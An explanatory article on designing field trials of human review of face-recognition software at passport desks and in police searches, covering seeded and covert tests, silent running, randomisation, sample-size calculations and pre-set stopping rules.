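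The most demanding form of combined judgement is synergy, in which a person and a machine together outperform either alone. Most people given an accurate face-matching machine do worse than the machine would alone, so a law that relied on human review to raise overall accuracy would usually fail. A law meant to prevent wrongful arrests could still succeed, because a reviewer who rejects some correct matches may also catch false matches, which matter more.

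Some evidence supports Green's claim about legitimacy. The Home Office cited review by trained users and investigators as a safeguard against racial bias in its database searches, although their review may leave the disparity unchanged. But the Home Office also bought a new algorithm, and Essex Police paused its cameras over test results even though operators were checking every alert. Human review did not stop either organisation from responding to flaws in the software.

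Many agencies also fall short of the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set. About a third of New York's searches lacked the required supervisor's check. Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO's audits of British forces found they needed to do more to ensure staff understood their roles and responsibilities. Better management could fix these failures, but not the difficulty of telling two near-identical strangers apart.

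The rules that require outside evidence are therefore better justified than those that require another look at the faces. Like the judge in Dane County, a detective who checks where a suspect was at the time of the crime has information that the machine lacks, while a second reviewer has only the same two photographs.

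## How to test a hybrid system in the field

To find out how many impostors its officers and software stop, a border agency has to test them together during ordinary work, using some cases whose answers it already knows. It can't learn this just by requiring officers to check every answer the software gives.

Suppose officers at a port's passport desks see the photograph from a passport's chip next to a new picture of the traveller, along with the software's answer, "match" or "no match". The agency is considering hiding that answer until the officer has given their own. When Kokje and colleagues compared these two displays in the laboratory, people who answered first left slightly more of the software's errors uncorrected, so the agency has good reason to test the change before adopting it.

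### The claim and the comparisons

The claim that "officers and software work better together" is too vague to test. A testable version would be that the new display will cut the share of impostors who get past the desk from 20% to 10%, while officers wrongly challenge no more than 2% of honest travellers, compared with 1% now. The 20% is invented, but close to the share of the closest lookalikes that volunteers accepted in the study by Edakoth and colleagues.

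The agency needs to compare four ways of deciding:

- officers alone, with the software's answer hidden throughout
- software alone, as if its answer had settled every case
- current practice, with the answer on the screen from the start
- the new pattern, in which officers answer first

The agency can record the software's output in every case and work out what would have happened if the software had decided alone. The trial therefore has three arms, with no separate group of travellers for the software.

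Leaving out a comparison could hide an important result. Suppose the new display cuts the share of impostors admitted from 20% to 10%, but the software alone would have admitted only 5%. The display helps, but officers are still admitting some impostors whom the software rejected.

### What to measure

The main outcome should be the result of the whole chain of checks, since that is what affects travellers. The agency also needs to know which person or machine made each error.

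| Measure | What the agency counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors admitted | Impostors who pass every check | Testers with other people's passports |
| Honest travellers challenged | People whom officers hold back because of their face | Ordinary traffic |
| Software errors caught | Impostors it accepted but the officer stopped, and honest people it rejected but the officer let through | Testers and ordinary traffic |
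| Correct software answers overturned | Impostors it rejected but the officer admitted, and honest people it accepted but the officer challenged | Testers and ordinary traffic |
| Time | Seconds per traveller and length of the queue | Desk computers |
| Harm | Minutes held, searches, missed flights and detentions | Follow-up of everyone challenged |

The agency should break down the errors by age, sex and ethnic group, because an average can hide a high rate of wrongful challenges in one group.

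The table should include harm to honest travellers because Gaube and colleagues define oversight as intended to reduce harm, and stopping the wrong person is a harm. It can also be the larger part of the result. If one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor, 100,000 travellers include ten. Cutting the share of impostors admitted from 20% to 10% stops one more of them. If wrongful challenges also rise from 1% to 1.5%, officers hold back about 500 more honest people. If the new display adds ten seconds per traveller, it takes about 278 extra hours of officers' time. An agency might accept the extra wrongful challenges and staff time to stop one more impostor, but it should know these figures before it decides.

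When an impostor gets through, the agency should also record how it happened, because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. The officer may not have looked at the faces, may have looked and wrongly decided they matched, or may have had doubts but let the traveller through because of the queue.

### Seeded tests in baggage screening

A seeded test puts a case with a known answer into normal work. Airports have long done this with baggage X-rays, a method called threat image projection. The system adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

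*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the projected items also did better in the covert tests. Their odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in projection score.

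However, the projected items were easier to find. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, while their average score on projected ones was higher and rose over the four years. An agency could therefore use such scores to compare people or methods, but it would overestimate security if it treated them as the share of real threats that staff catch.

Buser and colleagues also calculated how many tests it takes to rank individual screeners reliably. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. At first, it took about 93 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups, and 357 to reach 0.9, which is better suited to decisions about someone's job. By the last six months these numbers had roughly doubled, to 189 and 728, because nearly everyone scored well and the remaining differences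 were small. A port that spread 600 tests over 100 officers would give each officer six, far too few to judge anyone individually.

### How staff learn to spot the tests

Some of the rise in scores may have come from familiarity with the test images. The airport replaced at least 10% of them each year, so screeners could have seen many of the others repeatedly.

Test images can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as an object passing through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% when the system had added the item to a bag and 65% when it had added it to loose things in a tray. A screener who learns to look for these flaws will score well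 on tests without getting better at finding real guns.

Officers who review faces on a screen could learn to recognise the test photographs if these were sharper than usual or had a different background. The agency should take the photographs with its own cameras and never show an officer the same pair twice. Inserted images would not work well at a passport desk, because the officer can see the traveller and the printed passport. Testers have to go to the desk in person, carrying the passport of a consenting volunteer who looks like them.

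The main difficulty with covert tests is keeping them secret, as the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) found at airports. *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, says that screeners did worse when an outside contractor repeated tests that local staff had been running. The TSA concluded that its own results had probably overstated how well screeners performed, partly because local airports had trouble keeping the tests secret.

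The TSA's inspection office has since adopted several precautions that a border agency could copy. It tells the airport's security director only just before testing begins, gives testers a detailed cover story about their trip, and tests several checkpoints at once. It leaves after the first round because nobody can reliably stop news of the test from spreading. According to *Covert Testing*, an archived TSA web page, testers start again with harder tests once officers consistently discover the old ones.

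Seeding can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. The baggage system added an item to about 2.9% of bags. If 2.9% of travellers were testers, impostors would be nearly 300 times as common as in this example, and officers would probably become more suspicious. The agency could instead send 600 testers among three million travellers. Impostors would then make up about one traveller in 3,300, which is three times the natural rate but still rare. If the agency kept testing at that rate after the trial, officers would continue to work under the conditions it had measured.

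### Silent running

Silent running means recording the software's answer without showing it to the officer. The agency then has independent judgements from the officer and the software on the same travellers. If officers also rate how alike the faces are, the agency can work out how often the officer and the software make the same mistake, and whether averaging their judgements would have been more accurate than either alone.

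An agency that is about to introduce software can first run it without showing officers the results. This carries little risk, because officers go on working as before. If officers already see the results, hiding them for a trial would remove a safeguard. The agency could reduce that risk by alerting a supervisor whenever an officer admits someone the software has rejected. The trial would record the officer's original decision, and the supervisor could still stop the traveller before they left the hall.

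Running the software silently, with its answers hidden from officers, cannot show how they respond to those answers. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* reports experiments in which participants rated each pair of faces without help and then again with the software's output. Comparing the two ratings shows what the output changes, but the second may depend on the first. At a border, the agency would learn more by showing officers different displays for different travellers.

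### What to randomise

The agency can fairly choose at random between two displays if it would be willing to use either, but it should not choose at random whether to stop someone an officer believes is an impostor.

Choosing a display at random for each shift is simpler than changing it for every traveller, which would confuse officers and could let habits from one display carry over to the next. Over the trial, every officer works with all three displays, so a few very able officers cannot make one display look better than the others.

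The agency can also send a random sample of cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first officer's answer or the software's. The sample should include travellers whom both the officer and the software accepted, since nobody normally looks at those cases again. Two reviewers who agree can both be wrong, so a second review shows which cases need investigation but does not replace tests in which the correct answer is already known.

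If a change affects a whole site, such as new cameras, the agency can randomly choose when each site starts. With eight ports, two might switch each month. The agency can then compare each port with its own past and with ports that haven't switched yet. If errors fall everywhere in July because there are more staff, they will also fall at the ports that haven't switched.

The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition pilot in Croydon, south London, led to 170 arrests. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower in the six months to March 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, according to IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial*. The cameras may have contributed to the fall, but crime can also change from year to year for other reasons. If the force had introduced the cameras in several town centres in random order, it could have estimated how much of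 the fall they caused.

### How many impostors the trial needs

To compare two displays, the number of impostors needed in each arm is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares admitted under the old and new displays. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 20% to 10%, the formula gives

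7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196

or about 200 impostors per arm. The table also shows how many ordinary travellers would include that many impostors, at one in 10,000.

| Share of impostors admitted | Impostors per arm | Ordinary travellers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 20% to 10% | about 200 | 2 million |
| Falls from 20% to 15% | about 900 | 9 million |
| Falls from 10% to 5% | about 430 | 4.3 million |
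| Falls from 5% to 2.5% | about 900 | 9 million |

A very large airport, with 100,000 international arrivals a day, could supply two million travellers for each of two arms in about 40 days. But nobody would know which 400 of the four million were impostors, and the ones who got through would be the hardest to find. Using testers solves that problem and also reduces the number of travellers needed.

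Honest travellers are much easier to study. Detecting a rise in wrongful challenges from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 people per arm, and the agency can treat ordinary travellers as honest with very little error.

The trial needs at least 200 impostors per arm. That would give only about 50 in each of four ethnic groups, and if officers admitted ten of the 50 in one group, the true admission rate for that group could be anywhere from about 10% to 33%. To detect the same fall in every group separately, the trial would need about 800 impostors per arm. To measure how well officers catch the software's errors, it would also need about 200 impostors per arm whom the software accepts.

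The trial needs even more impostors if whole ports use different displays, because impostors at the same port meet the same staff and lighting, so their results are correlated. The correction is to multiply the number of impostors by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number at each port and ρ is the strength of that correlation. With 40 impostors per port and a modest ρ of 0.05, the trial would need about 580 per arm instead of 200. Changing displays by shift within each port avoids most of this increase.

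### Results that would stop deployment

After spending a year on a trial, managers may be tempted to find a reason to call it a success. They should therefore write down beforehand what each result will lead to. For the passport desks, the rules might be:

- Adopt the new display only if it admits fewer impostors than current practice and chance is an unlikely explanation.
- Reject it if officers challenge more than 2% of honest travellers.
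- Suspend it if officers challenge honest people from any ethnic group at more than twice the overall rate.
- Reconsider the officers' face check if officers and software together admit clearly more impostors than the software alone would.

These limits are only examples. Deciding how many delays are worth one stopped impostor is a political choice, and the agency should make it before anyone knows which display it would favour.

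The agency should also decide in advance how often it will check the results. If it tests for a difference five times as the data come in, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. The plan should also include rules for discarding tests. The TSA's inspection office sets these rules before testing starts, for instance to exclude officers who have already encountered the same test item.

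Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach in *READY or Not* for AI systems that do office work. They first set the reliability that people and AI must reach together. They then choose the cheapest rule for sending cases to a person and test it unchanged on new cases. In their example of auditing medical records, two AI systems working alone were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. An agency that compared only the software's accuracy would have missed this difference.

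Someone must also be responsible for acting on the results. GAO found that the TSA's inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, and that by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of them.

### What testing standards leave out

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish the main standards for testing biometric systems, the ISO/IEC 19795 series. According to Edakoth and colleagues, the series focuses on algorithm accuracy and does not address human review, although some parts cover staff who attend a system. A vendor can therefore follow the standards and still not know how many false matches an officer would catch.

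One part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Testing methodologies for operational evaluation* (2012), does deal with systems in everyday use. It sets requirements for test methods and reporting, and lists data that a working system can keep to monitor its performance. Its official status has been "to be revised" since March 2026, so the committee could add measures of human review.

A separate ISO/IEC technical report, *Evaluation of examiner assisted biometric applications* (2015), comes closer to what a border agency needs. It explains how to measure an expert and a machine separately and together. It notes that some organisations plant matches in examiners' work to keep them alert, and advises evaluators to consider doing the same. But it makes no specific recommendations, and it excludes staff who are not experts, including those overseeing people at entry and exit points.

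Its worked example for one-to-one comparison also leaves out an important error, which occurs when the machine rejects an impostor but the examiner lets them through. The example sends only honest people to the examiner after a machine rejection. In the earlier e-gate calculation, about 15% of impostors got into the country, but this formula would give an error rate of only 1% because it counts only the impostors whom the machine accepts.

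### Police trials that come close

The National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software had most of the elements of a good field test. During real police deployments, staff logged each volunteer's walks past the cameras by scanning a barcode on a badge. But the volunteers were not on the live watchlist, so they could not set off a correct alert for an officer to judge. Putting some of them on it would have tested the officers as well.

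The Metropolitan Police does something like this on a small scale. At its deployments, the software also looks for a chosen officer on duty nearby, so that staff can tell whether it still works (Biometric Update, *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*). This seeded test checks the software, but an operator who expects a colleague to appear has little to decide.

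Fussey and Murray recorded what officers decided during the London trials, but could not learn the identities of people whose alerts officers had rejected. Q Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* reports that the Croydon pilot produced one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by, and that officers spoke to that person before letting them go. That count does not include wanted people whom the software missed. Each of these trials had something the others lacked, and a police force could combine the volunteers, the live watchlist and the observers in one test.

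### What changes for police searches

A police search for an unknown person needs some seeded tests in which the person in the probe image has a photograph in the database, and others in which they don't. The second kind is essential because a reviewer who always picks the top face would do very well on the first.

A force could ask volunteers to walk past ordinary security cameras, and add custody-style photographs of half of them to a test copy of the database before the search. It could then add the camera images to the reviewers' queue unannounced, randomly assign each search to one reviewer or to two working separately, and count how often they confirm the right person, the wrong person or nobody.

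Detecting a fall in wrong confirmations from 20% to 10% takes about 200 searches per arm, all for people who are not in the database. The force should also check that the second reviewer isn't rejecting too many correct matches. Detecting a drop in correct confirmations from 70% to 60% takes about 350 searches per arm, all for people who are in the database. The total across both arms is about 1,100 searches, or 0.4% of the 291,341 that British police ran in the year to March 2026.

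Unlike border tests, these tests could cause the kind of wrongful arrest they are meant to help prevent. When the volunteer is absent from the database, every face on the candidate list belongs to a real person who has nothing to do with the case. If a reviewer confirms one of them and the result goes to a detective, that person could be arrested. Someone outside the investigation must therefore intercept every test result before it leaves the reviewers' office.

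The force then has to test detectives separately. It could give them files from closed cases in which DNA or other evidence had established who the culprit was, including some where the face match was wrong. Detectives would write down which checks they would make and whether they would seek an arrest, but they would not contact anyone. A conviction that rested mainly on the face match would not be reliable enough proof of who the culprit was. ISO/IEC similarly warns that the supposed truth may itself come from the process under test.

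For live cameras, the force could put photographs of volunteers on the watchlist to test whether operators recognise correct alerts. It could add photographs of people who look like the volunteers to test whether operators reject false ones. Officers would sometimes stop volunteers who had agreed to be stopped, and observers could record what happened between the alert and the end of the stop.

### Objections about ethics, secrecy and cost

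Testing officers without their knowledge may seem unfair, so the agency can tell them that tests take place but not when, as airports do with baggage screeners. It can also promise not to discipline anyone over the results, since six tests per officer would be poor evidence for disciplinary action. The testers need legal authority to carry another person's passport, and a way to end the test quickly if an officer tries to arrest them.

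Travellers cannot realistically consent to one display or the other, but they don't choose the agency's software now either. An agency that changes its screens without a trial is also experimenting on travellers, and it learns less from doing so. An independent ethics committee should still approve the plan and have the power to stop the trial.

Publishing the results could help criminals. If an impostor knew that one port admitted 20% of lookalikes, he could choose to cross there. GAO reached a reasonable compromise when it reported on the TSA's tests. It put the detection rates in a classified report, then published a version that described the methods and the faults in the tests and made nine recommendations. A border agency could likewise publish the trial plan and whether the new display passed, but give the error rates for each port only to its regulator.

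Most of the cost comes from finding people who look alike. If each tester can go through passport control ten times a day, 600 tests take 60 working days of testers' time. A pool of 2,090 people, the number in the study by Edakoth and colleagues, contains about 2.2 million possible pairs, but only about 22 would pass a threshold with a false match rate of one in 100,000. Finding 200 such pairs would take a pool of about 6,300 people. Recruiting brothers and sisters would be cheaper, but relatives may resemble each other differently from unrelated lookalikes.

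### What seeded tests cannot measure

Testers who know they won't go to prison may behave more calmly than real impostors, or less convincingly. Researchers also choose the testers' passports, and if the photos look more like the testers, more of them will get through even when officers check just as carefully. The trial can therefore show which display helps officers stop more of the same testers, but it cannot show how many real impostors enter the country.

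Testers can only try the kinds of fraud that someone has thought to include. In 2017, the TSA office responsible for testing screeners' performance used 30 scenarios. Only one involved the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, though the agency's own risk assessment had listed 20 ways to attack through those lanes. A border agency could make the same mistake by testing only with lookalikes. If it never sends anyone with a passport photograph that blends two faces, it won't learn how well its officers and software detect that fraud.
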